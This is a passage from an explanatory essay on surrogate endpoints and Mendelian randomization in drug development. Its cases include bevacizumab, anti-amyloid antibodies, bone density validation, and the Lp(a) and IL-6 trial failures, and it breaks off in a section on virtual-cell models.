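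Later CETP blockers that lacked these side effects did not raise deaths in the same way, which suggests that most of the harm was specific to torcetrapib. One of them, evacetrapib, more than doubled HDL in a trial of about 12,000 people but did not change their rate of heart attacks and strokes. HDL therefore seems to have been a poor surrogate for two reasons. HDL levels did not reflect torcetrapib's harmful effect, and raising HDL may not have done any good. Genetic studies also give little support to the idea that HDL itself protects the heart.

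### Bevacizumab and the growth of tumours

Bevacizumab blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels. In 2008 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer, based on a trial called E2100 in which the drug delayed the growth or spread of tumours (progression). The maker, Genentech, had to confirm the benefit in further trials. Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues collected the results in *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (2015). Each row compares chemotherapy plus bevacizumab with chemotherapy alone in patients who had not yet had chemotherapy for advanced disease.

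| Trial and chemotherapy | Patients enrolled | Gain in median time without progression | Hazard ratio for progression | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 722 | 5.5 months | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| AVADO, docetaxel | 736 | 0.9 months | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| RIBBON-1, taxane or anthracycline | 622 | 1.2 months | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| RIBBON-1, capecitabine | 615 | 2.9 months | 0.69 | 0.88 |

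Bevacizumab significantly delayed progression in every comparison but had no significant effect on survival in any of them. Severe side effects affected 37% of patients on the drug and 23% of the others.

Part of the problem was that E2100 probably exaggerated the delay. Patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug, and the trial stopped after 65% of the planned events. Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, argued in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (2010) that the early result may have been a "random high". In a later trial of the same combination with paclitaxel, median time without progression was 11.0 months with bevacizumab and 8.8 months without it, according to *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer*.

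The trials were too small to rule out a modest effect of bevacizumab on survival. If it had lengthened median survival from 24 months to 26, the hazard ratio would have been about 0.92, and a trial would have needed about 4,900 deaths to detect this reliably. The trials in the table enrolled fewer than 2,700 patients in total. *Efficacy and Safety of Bevacizumab Combined with Chemotherapy* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2015) pooled the available trials and found no significant gain, but it could easily have missed a benefit of a month or two.

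Pazdur thought that delaying progression on a scan by a month or two was too little to justify approval, given the side effects. He didn't need to prove that the drug had no benefit. Scans had determined about 80% of the progression events, and most patients had few symptoms when they enrolled, so a delay in progression didn't necessarily mean that they felt better. Genentech had no evidence of better symptoms or quality of life. The FDA withdrew the breast cancer approval in November 2011. Bevacizumab has kept its approval for bowel cancer, where an early trial found that it lengthened both survival and time without progression. Time without progression can therefore be a better guide to a drug's benefit in one disease than in another.

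### Clearing amyloid from the brain

Alzheimer's trials would benefit greatly from a good surrogate endpoint, because decline is slow and hard to measure. Amyloid plaques, one candidate, build up for decades before symptoms appear. Rare mutations that increase amyloid cause the disease early in life, which is good reason to suspect that amyloid causes other cases too. Researchers can measure plaques in living patients with a PET scan, and several antibodies remove them.

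Biogen ran two trials of one such antibody, aducanumab, with the same design. The high dose cleared a large share of the plaque in both. On the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, patients on that dose declined 0.39 points less than patients on placebo in one trial and 0.03 points more in the other. The FDA's advisers were not persuaded that the drug worked, but the agency granted accelerated approval in June 2021 because it judged that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024, before the confirmatory trial finished.

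Later antibodies produced more consistent results. In a trial of 1,795 people, lecanemab slowed decline by 0.45 points over 18 months. *Clinical amyloid and tau positron emission tomography imaging in Alzheimer's disease* reports that it reduced plaque by about 55 centiloids, on a scale where a typical Alzheimer's patient scores about 100. Donanemab cleared more than 80 centiloids in an early trial and slowed decline by about 0.7 points in a later one. The FDA gave full approval to lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, both because of their clinical results.

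The gantenerumab results are harder to interpret. The drug removed roughly as much plaque as lecanemab, and patients taking it declined 0.31 points less than those on placebo in one trial and 0.19 points less in the other, but neither difference was significant. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* describes this as a lack of efficacy despite robust plaque removal. Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026), in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, count the results in favour of the surrogate, because the small benefit is consistent with what the other antibodies achieved for a given amount of plaque removal. Several of these researchers work for Biogen, which sells lecanemab with its partner Eisai. Both readings fit the data, since a true effect of about 0.3 points would often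 fail to reach significance.

*Critical assessment of anti-amyloid-β monoclonal antibodies effects in Alzheimer’s disease* found that, across trials, plaque removal had a correlation of 0.59 with benefit on the CDR-SB and 0.70 with benefit on a test of memory and thinking. The *R*² values are about 0.35 and 0.49, below the usual cut-offs for surrogates. Some of this association may only reflect the difference between antibodies that remove plaque and those that hardly do, so it is weaker evidence on whether removing twice as much plaque doubles the benefit.

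*Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (April 2026), a Cochrane review, pooled 17 trials of seven antibodies in 20,342 people. The effect on memory and thinking was 0.11 standard deviations, which the review classed as trivial. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen treated patient would have a 53% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen untreated one. The review also concluded that successfully removing amyloid did not seem to bring meaningful benefits.

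Critics objected that 15 of the 17 trials had tested failed or withdrawn drugs (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). This matters for the conclusion about amyloid because eight of the trials tested bapineuzumab, crenezumab or solanezumab, which barely changed plaque levels according to Chen and colleagues. Averaging them with drugs that do clear plaque can't show what clearing plaque achieves. But even for aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab together, the benefit on the CDR-SB was very small, at 0.14 standard deviations. That figure may also be inflated, because the antibodies often cause brain swelling that shows on scans, and patients or staff who learned of it could guess who was on the drug.

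Supporters also argue that the benefit grows with time. Eisai and Biogen reported in November 2026 that after five years, patients on lecanemab were 2.05 points better off than people in an observational study, according to EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts*. But the randomised comparison had ended after 18 months, and people who stay in a trial for five years are probably healthier than those who leave. Amyloid removal therefore seems to predict some benefit, but one too small for a scan to show whether a new antibody is worth taking.

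### HIV, blood pressure and LDL cholesterol

The CD4 count was a disappointing surrogate endpoint in HIV research. CD4 cells are immune cells that the virus destroys, and people with few of them are at high risk of AIDS. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people without symptoms took the drug zidovudine either immediately or when their disease progressed. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts about 30 cells per microlitre higher, but three-year survival was 92% in that group and 94% in the group that waited.

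Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, turned out to be more useful. In a 1997 trial, 1,156 patients took two older drugs with or without a new one, indinavir. Adding indinavir suppressed the virus in far more patients, and 6% of those who took it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those who didn't. Later drugs also achieved lasting suppression and kept people alive. Regulators now approve HIV drugs based mainly on the share of patients whose virus is undetectable after 48 weeks. The virus causes the disease, and these drugs stop it from copying itself, so a drug is unlikely to suppress the virus for years without helping patients, unless it is toxic.

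The evidence for blood pressure is larger. A 2016 meta-analysis by Ettehad and colleagues, covering 123 trials and more than 600,000 participants, found that lowering systolic pressure by 10 mm Hg reduced major cardiovascular events by about 20% and deaths by 13%. Yet *Proxy Praxis*, an article from the Washington think tank IFP, puts the trial-level *R*² of diastolic pressure (the lower reading) for stroke at 0.58, which is below the usual cut-off for a surrogate. Regulators still trust blood pressure as a surrogate, partly because several types of drug that lower it in different ways all prevent strokes.

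Evidence from different kinds of drug also supports LDL cholesterol as a surrogate endpoint. In a pooled analysis of 26 trials with about 170,000 participants, lowering LDL by 1 mmol per litre with statins cut major vascular events by about 22%. Ezetimibe, which reduces the absorption of cholesterol in the gut, later prevented about as many events as the statin trials would predict from its effect on LDL. Genetic studies also support LDL as a surrogate. Romanni, Lewis and Morrison (2024), in *Slow Aging, Extend Healthy Life*, credit LDL with making the development of statins possible, and want governments to fund a search for similar markers of ageing.

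Even these two surrogates combined would not have predicted torcetrapib's harm. Patients in that trial started with an LDL of about 2.1 mmol per litre, so a 25% fall should have multiplied major events by about 0.88, and the rise in blood pressure should have multiplied them by about 1.13. The predicted ratio was therefore 0.99, but the observed ratio was 1.25. The calculation is crude, but refining either slope would not have revealed a harm that worked through neither cholesterol nor blood pressure.

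### Bone density

Bone density has the best-documented recent validation of any surrogate. In 2013 academics in a project called SABRE began collecting the original data from more than 50 trials of osteoporosis drugs. In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. The surrogate is the difference between the drug and placebo groups in the percentage change in hip bone density.

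| Fracture type | Trials with density at 24 months | Trial-level *R*² (95% interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, seen on X-ray | 14 | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.43% |
| All fractures with symptoms | 15 | 0.71 (0.32–0.83) | 2.04% |

IFP gives a threshold of 3.18% for hip fractures, which are rarer. Researchers could therefore expect a drug that raised hip density by 2.5% more than placebo to reduce fractures overall, but they could not be confident that it prevented hip fractures, the most dangerous kind. The intervals around *R*² are wide because each analysis has only 14 or 15 data points, despite covering more than 70,000 patients.

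The FDA (2025) announced on 19 December that it had qualified the change in hip bone density at 24 months as a validated surrogate for fractures in Phase III trials for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Any developer can now use it for that purpose without negotiating again. IFP expects trials to need 500 to 1,000 patients instead of 10,000 or more, and to cost less than $100 million. Each patient still has to take the drug for two years. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, reports that simulated trials of about 500 people generally led to the same conclusion whether they measured density or fractures.

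Bone density is a surrogate only for a drug's benefit. In Vilaca's analysis, odanacatib raised bone density and prevented about as many fractures as that increase predicted. Its maker, Merck, nevertheless abandoned it because it appeared to increase the risk of stroke in a trial programme with more than 16,000 women. If none of 250 women taking a drug had a particular side effect, the risk of that side effect could still be as high as about 1.2%. Smaller trials are faster partly because they collect less information about harm, so regulators will have to get that information another way, perhaps by following patients after approval.

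Kawaguchi also warns against applying the result to individuals. Drugs that produce larger average gains in bone density prevent more fractures, but a woman whose density rises by 4% isn't necessarily safer than one whose density rises by 2%. Fracture risk also depends on falls and on features of bone that the scan doesn't measure.

### Why the type of drug matters

Bone density failed as a surrogate for fracture risk when fluoride was tested as a treatment for osteoporosis. In a four-year trial of 202 women published in 1990, fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about 35% but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and women on fluoride had about three times as many fractures elsewhere as those on placebo. Fluoride replaces part of the mineral in bone, which makes the bone denser but more brittle. Most other osteoporosis drugs change how fast cells break down or build bone,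 and the resulting bone is normal enough that higher density means greater strength. An accurate density scan can therefore be a poor guide to bone strength when a drug changes the mineral itself.

HIV drugs raise CD4 counts by suppressing the virus, whereas interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, makes the cells multiply. In ESPRIT, a trial of 4,111 patients, interleukin-2 increased counts by an average of about 160 cells per cubic millimetre of blood, much more than early zidovudine had. But it didn't reduce serious infections or deaths. Perhaps the extra cells did little to fight infection, or the treatment did some harm that offset their benefit.

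A drug can also affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate, even if the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome is unchanged. In the ALLHAT trial, patients taking doxazosin for high blood pressure had about twice as much heart failure as those taking a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete salt and water. Their systolic pressure was only 2 to 3 mm Hg higher, which would account for about 10% more heart failure, based on the relationship Ettehad and colleagues found between blood pressure and heart failure. The diuretic probably prevented heart failure in other ways, such as by removing fluid.

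Vilaca and colleagues tried to test whether bone density works as a surrogate for fractures across types of drug, but most of their trials used drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. Adding the other types to the 24-month analysis left *R*² about the same, which is unsurprising because it added only two trials. The 12-month analysis added five. Romosozumab, which builds bone as well as slowing its loss, raised density by about 6%, and its effect on fractures fell within the prediction limits. Three drugs related to parathyroid hormone prevented more spinal fractures than predicted, though those trials were small. None of the 22 trials tested fluoride.

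IFP argues that the fluoride result hardly matters today, because developers must now show in animals that a drug makes bone stronger as well as denser. If that is right, rat studies make the surrogate safer to use, because researchers can measure strength directly by breaking the bones and so catch drugs that, like fluoride, make bone denser but not stronger. Kawaguchi still thinks a drug with a truly new mechanism may need additional evidence. The best candidates for approval on a surrogate are therefore drugs that work like those already tested, which seriously limits how much surrogates can speed up the most original drugs.

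### How good are the surrogates regulators accept?

The FDA grants full approval based on a surrogate only if the surrogate is known to predict clinical benefit. Accelerated approval, introduced in 1992 for serious diseases with poor treatments, requires only that the surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, but the company must run a confirmatory trial. Tofersen's effect on neurofilament met this lower standard. Chen and colleagues count more than 300 accelerated approvals so far.

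Many accepted surrogates have never had an analysis like SABRE's. In 2024, Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined 37 surrogates that the FDA lists for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them (59%), they found no published meta-analysis linking the surrogate to clinical outcomes. Most of the rest lacked strong evidence too. Without such an analysis, there is no good published estimate of how often a surrogate misleads, though it may still be a good one, and some of these may rest on convincing biology.

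Confirmatory trials of cancer drugs give a rough idea of how often surrogate endpoints predict clinical benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed accelerated approvals granted between 2013 and 2017, each for one drug in one cancer. After more than five years, 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. But the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to full approval, often because the drug improved another surrogate in the confirmatory trial, such as time without progression. Ten had been withdrawn and seven were still pending. Some of the drugs without a demonstrated benefit may still help patients, since some trials were unfinished and others were too small to detect a modest gain in survival. But patients had been taking many of these drugs for years without anyone knowing whether they helped. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require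 that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

Better surrogates would also change which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA accepts surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. As with disease models, though, companies have little reason to pay for validation that their rivals can also use. SABRE had only about $2 million over more than a decade, less than 1% of the cost of a typical fracture trial. Two of the five surrogates now in the FDA's qualification programme are measures of liver stiffness, and in both cases the sponsor owns the measuring technology.

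SABRE took 12 years, although doctors had used bone density since the 1980s and all the trials had already been run. Much of that time was spent finding datasets, negotiating access to them and waiting for the FDA. Better organisation could shorten these steps, and AI might help. Validating a new marker is harder. To learn whether it predicts outcomes across drugs, researchers need trials in which several drugs changed the marker and investigators followed patients until enough of them had fractures, became disabled or died. IFP thinks this could take several decades under the current system. Researchers could save some of that time by measuring new markers in frozen blood from earlier trials, but only for diseases in which some drugs have already worked.

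## Mendelian randomization as a substitute for trials

Researchers can use Mendelian randomization to estimate whether changing a trait changes the risk of disease before any drug has changed that trait. They study people who randomly inherited gene variants that raise or lower it.

Martijn Katan, a Dutch nutrition scientist, suggested the idea in 1986. People with low cholesterol seemed to get more cancer, and nobody knew whether low cholesterol caused the cancer or early cancer lowered cholesterol. Katan pointed out that some people have low cholesterol from birth because of a variant of the APOE gene. If low cholesterol caused cancer, these people should get it more often.

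The method works because inheritance resembles random assignment in a trial. A parent with two versions of a gene passes one to each child at random, regardless of whether the child will later smoke or exercise. Carriers and non-carriers of a variant are therefore a bit like the two arms of a trial that started at conception. Few people know which variants they carry, which is a form of blinding, and a disease can't change the genes a person was born with.

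### The assumptions and the ratio

A variant is a valid stand-in for a treatment if three things are true:

- the variant affects the trait
- the variant shares no common cause with the outcome
- the variant affects the outcome only through the trait.

Mendelian randomization assumes that a genetic variant is associated with the exposure being studied, that it shares no causes with the outcome, and that it affects the outcome only through that exposure. Researchers can check the first assumption directly. The second can fail because inheritance is random within a family but not across a population. If a variant is common in an ethnic group that also eats a lot of salt, it can seem to cause high blood pressure even if it has no effect. Analysts adjust for ancestry or compare siblings to reduce this bias. Nobody can fully test the third assumption, because a variant may have effects that nobody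 has measured.

If all three hold, then

effect of the trait on the outcome = (effect of the variant on the outcome) / (effect of the variant on the trait).

Suppose that a variant lowers LDL cholesterol by 0.4 mmol per litre and the risk of coronary disease by 20%. Relative risks multiply, so the calculation uses logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223, and dividing by 0.4 gives −0.558, which corresponds to a relative risk of 0.57, or a 43% lower risk, for each mmol per litre reduction in LDL. The example is realistic, since Ference and colleagues (2012) used nine LDL variants and estimated a reduction in risk of about 55% per mmol per litre.

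In the statin trials, the same reduction in LDL cut major vascular events by only about 22%. The usual explanation is that LDL builds up in artery walls over decades. Carriers of the variant have had lower LDL all their lives, while people in statin trials typically took the drug for about five years, starting in late middle age.

The length of exposure can't be all that matters, though. By the age of 60, carriers of the variant have avoided 24 mmol-years of LDL (0.4 × 60), while a patient who takes a statin that lowers LDL by 1 mmol per litre for five years avoids 5. If only the lifetime total mattered, the statin would cut risk by about 5%, far less than it does. Recent LDL must matter more than LDL from decades ago, perhaps because lowering it makes existing plaques less likely to rupture. Researchers can convert lifelong effects into trial effects for LDL because they have trial results,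 but for a new trait they have to guess the conversion.

### PCSK9, HDL and C-reactive protein

The protein PCSK9 reduces the liver's ability to remove LDL from the blood. In 2006, Cohen and colleagues reported on a 15-year study of Americans. Among Black participants, those with a variant that disables PCSK9 had 28% less LDL and 88% less coronary disease. Only 85 people carried the variant, and one of them developed the disease, so the 88% estimate is very uncertain. Among white participants, a milder variant was associated with 15% less LDL and 47% less disease.

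Drug companies then developed antibodies against PCSK9. In the FOURIER trial of 27,564 patients, one of these antibodies, evolocumab, lowered LDL by about 1.45 mmol per litre and the risk of the main cardiovascular outcome by 15% over a median of 2.2 years. The lifelong slope in the worked example would have predicted a 55% reduction in risk, and the statin slope 30%. The genetic evidence was therefore useful for finding an excellent target, but the lifelong slope greatly overestimated the benefit in a short trial.

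Mendelian randomization correctly predicted that raising HDL would not prevent heart attacks. People with a certain variant of the gene LIPG have higher HDL than others but otherwise similar cholesterol. Voight and colleagues (2012) calculated that if HDL protected the heart as much as ordinary observational studies suggested, these people should have 13% fewer heart attacks. They had practically as many as everyone else (an odds ratio of 0.99). In later large trials, niacin and evacetrapib raised HDL without preventing heart attacks.

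C-reactive protein (CRP), which the liver makes during inflammation, is a similar case. People with higher levels have more coronary disease. The risk ratio was 1.33 per standard deviation in the observational data that the CRP Coronary Heart Disease Genetics Collaboration used in 2011, but 1.00 when the collaboration looked at genetic variants that raise CRP. CRP therefore seems to be a marker of whatever causes the disease. No large outcome trial has tested a drug that lowers only CRP, so the prediction that lowering it would not prevent coronary disease has had a less direct test.

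### Lipoprotein(a)

Most of these predictions were made when some trial evidence was already available. Two large trials that reported in 2026 were harder tests, because the genetic evidence came first and most experts believed it.

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached. About one person in five has a high level, and genes determine about 90% of the variation, according to DocCheck's *Lipoprotein(a): Viel Senkung um nichts* (2026). This strong genetic influence makes Lp(a) almost ideal for Mendelian randomization. Clarke and colleagues found in 2009 that two variants in its gene, LPA, strongly raised both Lp(a) and the risk of coronary disease. Mishra notes in *Trial Tuesday* (2026) that statins don't lower Lp(a), so a drug that did might add something new.

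In 2018, Burgess and colleagues found that each 10 mg per decilitre of genetically lower Lp(a) was associated with 5.8% less coronary disease. They estimated that a drug would have to lower Lp(a) by about 100 mg per decilitre to match the benefit of lowering LDL by 1 mmol per litre, which reduces coronary disease by about 22% in trials. This estimate assumes that treatment started late in life achieves the same share of the benefit of lifelong lowering for Lp(a) as it does for LDL.

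Novartis tested its drug pelacarsen in Lp(a)HORIZON, a trial of 8,322 people with cardiovascular disease. The drug lowered Lp(a) by 78%, and everyone in the trial had started with at least 70 mg per decilitre. Burgess's figures imply these benefits:

| Starting Lp(a) | Reduction from the drug | Lower risk if lifelong | Lower risk in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mg/dL | 55 mg/dL | 28% | 13% |
| 100 mg/dL | 78 mg/dL | 37% | 17% |
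| 150 mg/dL | 117 mg/dL | 50% | 25% |

The trial found no benefit. After a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of patients on pelacarsen and 12.1% of those on placebo had had a major cardiovascular event, a hazard ratio of 1.02. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) defines such an event as cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke or an urgent procedure to open heart arteries. With roughly 1,000 events, the 95% confidence interval should run from about 0.90 to 1.15, so the trial rules out most of the predicted benefits. It may not rule out the smallest, because 20.6% of patients on pelacarsen stopped taking it early.

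One researcher quoted in Schwitzer's *What we can learn from “slam dunk” trials that failed* (2026) said a positive result had been "uniformly expected". One of several explanations since came from Almudena Castro, a Madrid cardiologist, who told SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026) that being born with high Lp(a) is very different from lowering it at 60, when the plaques have already formed. This may be right, but only if Lp(a) does its damage earlier than LDL or in a way that is harder to reverse, because lowering LDL at 60 does help.

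Stefan Blankenberg, a Hamburg cardiologist quoted by DocCheck, suggests that the patients may already have been treated too well for another drug to help. Their average LDL was only 65 mg per decilitre and 95% took statins. But nearly everyone in FOURIER took statins too, and evolocumab still helped them. He also suggests that pelacarsen may not have lowered Lp(a) enough, but patients with the highest starting levels or the largest reductions did no better than the others.

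Two newer drugs, olpasiran and lepodisiran, lower Lp(a) by more than 90%, and results are due in about two years. If the earlier drug failed only because it was too weak, lowering Lp(a) by somewhat over 90% would have to produce a worthwhile benefit where lowering it by 78% produced none, which seems unlikely. Trials in people who don't yet have heart disease would be a better test of Castro's explanation.

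### Interleukin-6

Interleukin-6 (IL-6) is a signalling protein that promotes inflammation and makes the liver produce CRP. The genetic evidence for blocking it came mainly from a common variant in the gene for its receptor, IL6R. In 2012, Sarwar and colleagues combined data on more than 200,000 people and found that each copy of the variant was associated with 7.5% less CRP and 3.4% less coronary disease. CRP probably doesn't cause the disease, but it is a useful measure of how strongly a variant or drug blocks IL-6.

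Novo Nordisk tested ziltivekimab, an antibody against IL-6, in 6,376 people with cardiovascular disease, chronic kidney disease and raised CRP. *ZEUS* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the drug lowered CRP by 64 percentage points more than placebo. If the ratio from the variant had held over such a large change, cardiovascular events would have fallen by roughly a third. Instead, they occurred in 17.6% of patients on the drug and 17.7% of those on placebo (hazard ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

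That extrapolation is crude, because it scales up the effect of a small genetic change more than tenfold. Still, the largest plausible benefit in ZEUS was 12%. Serious infections were also more common on ziltivekimab than on placebo (20.4% vs 17.9% of patients), as were serious blood clots in the veins (1.6% vs 0.6%). Harms like these might never show up in people with a variant that slightly weakens IL-6 signalling.

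The investigators point out that the most consistent genetic evidence is for variants in the IL-6 receptor, whereas ziltivekimab binds IL-6 itself. Paul Ridker, who led the trial, thinks it may also have enrolled the wrong patients. They were about ten years older than those in CANTOS, a 2017 trial in which canakinumab did reduce cardiovascular events. Canakinumab blocks a different inflammatory signal, interleukin-1β. Another ziltivekimab trial, in people with acute coronary disease, is still running.

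The CANTOS result conflicted with earlier genetic evidence. Two years before, a Mendelian randomization study had found that variants that raise levels of the body's own interleukin-1 blocker were associated with slightly more coronary disease. Anyone who relied on that study would have expected canakinumab to do harm. The difference may be because the natural blocker acts on two forms of interleukin-1 and canakinumab acts on only one, but researchers didn't have good reason to look for that explanation until after the trial.

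### What 2.6 times means

A handful of famous cases can't show how useful genetics is on average. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) matched 29,476 pairs of drug target and disease from an industry database against known links between genes and diseases. It found genetic support for 2,166 pairs (7.3%), meaning that variants in the target's gene affected the disease or a very similar trait. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as those without it, and 3.7 times as likely when the support came from rare inherited diseases, where the responsible gene is usually clear.

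Chancellor's overall success rate is 6.7%. If 7.3% of programmes have genetic support and succeed 2.6 times as often as the rest, about 16% of supported programmes would succeed, compared with 6% of the others. Companies would start six or seven supported programmes for each approval, instead of about 17 unsupported ones, but five out of six supported programmes would still fail.

The failures of pelacarsen and ziltivekimab don't contradict Minikel's result. Even if genetic support raised the pass rate in Phase III from 55% to 70%, two drugs with that support would still both fail 9% of the time.

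The 2.6-fold higher success rate also doesn't prove that genetics caused the extra successes. Companies may put more money into programmes with genetic support, or genetic support may be more common in diseases that researchers understand well. Other evidence is consistent with a causal role, however. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) examined more than 28,000 trials that had stopped early and found that those stopped for lack of efficacy were less likely to have genetic support.

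Minikel and colleagues also counted any convincing link between a gene and a disease, a looser standard than Mendelian randomization. Zheng and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing the method. They used it to estimate the effects of about 1,000 blood proteins on 225 diseases and traits, and found that drug programmes it supported were more likely to have reached approval. However, nearly a third of the apparent effects failed a further check of whether the same variant, rather than two neighbouring ones, was responsible for both the protein and the disease.

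Minikel found that the size of the genetic effect made little difference to a target's chance of success. A variant may change a protein only slightly, while a drug can nearly eliminate it, so a weak genetic effect is no reason to drop a target. But a strong effect, like that of LPA, does not guarantee that a drug will succeed.

### How the method goes wrong

Many variants have several effects, which breaks the third assumption. In 2015, Holmes and colleagues used 48 variants linked to HDL and found that each unit of higher HDL went with 47% less coronary disease. But many of these variants also affect LDL or triglycerides, another blood fat. When the team kept only the 19 variants without clear effects on other fats, the reduction shrank to 9%, with too much uncertainty to rule out no effect. Statistical methods can correct for such side effects if most of the variants are valid, or if the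 side effects follow no pattern. Variants in the gene for the drug's target are usually less prone to this problem, but there may be only one or two of them.

Weak instruments, variants that barely affect the trait, can bias the genetic estimate towards the misleading observational one. In a small sample, carriers and non-carriers also differ by chance in diet, income and so on, and these differences can outweigh the variant's effect on the trait. Analysts measure strength with the *F*-statistic, which for one variant is roughly the number of people multiplied by the share of the trait's variation that the variant explains. The bias is roughly 1/*F* of the gap between the true effect and the observational estimate. A variant that explains 0.1% of the variation has an *F* of 5 in 5,000 people, so the bias is about 20% of that gap. In 100,000 people, *F* is 100 and the bias is about 1%. When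 Burgess and Thompson split data on CRP and fibrinogen, a clotting protein, into smaller pieces in 2011, the pooled genetic estimate moved towards the observational correlation. When the data on the trait and the disease come from separate groups of people, weak instruments instead make real effects look smaller.

Researchers also use genetic variants that affect the risk of getting a disease to predict how it will progress in patients. These predictions can be wrong. Each copy of the risk variant in the 9p21 region of the genome raises the chance of a first coronary event by roughly a fifth, but Patel and colleagues (2019) found almost no effect on later events in more than 100,000 people who already had coronary disease. The processes that start a disease may differ from those that make it worse.

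Studying only people who already have a disease can also hide a variant's real effect. Suppose that half of all people carry a risk variant and half smoke, and that the risk of heart disease is 2% with neither, 10% with one and 18% with both. Among those who get the disease, 64% of carriers smoke, compared with 83% of non-carriers. The extra smoking worsens the non-carriers' later health, so the variant looks less harmful than it is. This makes it hard to interpret a 2017 study by Zewinger and colleagues, in which LPA variants did not predict death among people with coronary disease. The result could have been a selection effect, or an early sign that HORIZON, which enrolled such people, might fail.

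A drug can have effects that the genetic variants used to mimic it lack. Torcetrapib, which blocks the protein CETP, raised blood pressure. Sofat and colleagues reported in 2010 that variants which weaken CETP change cholesterol much as the drug did but don't raise blood pressure, so even a flawless genetic study of CETP couldn't have predicted that side effect.

The newest problem is the number of bad papers. Free databases now hold genetic results for thousands of traits, and free software can run an analysis in minutes. One popular template tests 731 measurements of immune cells against a single disease. At the usual significance threshold, about 37 of them would appear to cause the disease by chance alone, and an author can report the most interesting ones with a plausible explanation. In 2024, Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith, who had himself done much to popularise the method,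 complained of a "deluge" of misleading papers, and some journals now reject routine analyses of this kind. Faster software makes the problem worse because it produces more analyses without supplying the scarce biological knowledge needed to judge whether their assumptions hold.

### Scannell's objection

Jack Scannell is sceptical of what he calls "genetic triumphalism", the belief that genetics and molecular biology have won. He told Lubroth that the meaning of a drug target has changed. In the 1960s, researchers inferred that a receptor existed from how tissues responded to drugs, so a target was, almost by definition, something a drug could usefully affect. By the 1990s, a target was a single protein made by a known gene, which was convenient for screening but didn't ensure that a drug could usefully affect it.

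He also argues that some important drugs are "magic shotguns" that act on many proteins at once. Many psychiatric drugs work this way, and he sees no simple relationship between the receptors they bind and their effects on patients. Researchers found the first antipsychotics and the diabetes drug metformin without knowing their targets. A search for single genes would be unlikely to lead to such a drug, since no variant has the same effects.

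But human genetics had little to do with most of the target-based programmes he criticises. Only 7.3% of Minikel's pairs had genetic support, so the poor productivity of the past few decades reflects mainly targets chosen in other ways. Genetics has also done better in psychiatry than one might expect from his argument. A 2014 study found a genetic association with schizophrenia near the gene for the D2 dopamine receptor, which nearly all antipsychotics block. The finding came some 60 years after the first antipsychotic, but it suggests that a genetic search could have found the most important target.

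Scannell accepts part of this, telling Lubroth that a hypothesis about a target is more likely to be right if human genetics supports it, and that working on one target at a time may be right for diseases caused by a single gene. Minikel's comparison doesn't settle the rest of the disagreement, because it covers only targets, with and without genetic support. Nobody has made a similar comparison with drugs found by observing their effects in whole animals or patients, and the older discoveries of that kind were made when rules were looser and competition was weaker.

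## Virtual cells

Human genetics can suggest which gene a drug should target, but it reveals little about what else the drug will change inside a cell. A virtual cell is a computer model meant to predict how a cell will respond to a perturbation, which is a deliberate change such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. If the predictions were accurate, researchers could try out millions of perturbations without growing any cells.

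*How to build the virtual cell with artificial intelligence* (2024), by Charlotte Bunne and colleagues, proposes a large neural network trained on many kinds of data, from DNA sequences to microscope images. The network would describe molecules, cells and tissues in a common numerical form. Researchers would attach "virtual instruments" to it. Some instruments would turn the numerical description into something a biologist can measure, such as an image, and others would simulate the effect of a mutation or a drug.

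Most existing models are much narrower. They take the gene activity of untreated cells and the identity of a perturbation, and predict the gene activity afterwards. Gene activity here means how many RNA copies a cell contains of each of nearly 20,000 genes. Most published tests of virtual cells test only this prediction.

### What the models learn from

Much of the data comes from a method called Perturb-seq. Researchers give a large pool of cells a mixture of guide molecules, so that most cells get one guide, and each guide directs the gene-editing system CRISPR to one gene. A common variant, CRISPRi, reduces the gene's activity without cutting the DNA. Some days later, the researchers read the RNA in each cell and identify its guide, which shows which gene was targeted. One experiment can cover thousands of genes. Reading the RNA destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same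 cell before and after the change and have to compare groups of cells.

Tahoe-100M is a similar collection for drugs. It has about 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines, which researchers treated with nearly 400 drugs, most of them at several doses.

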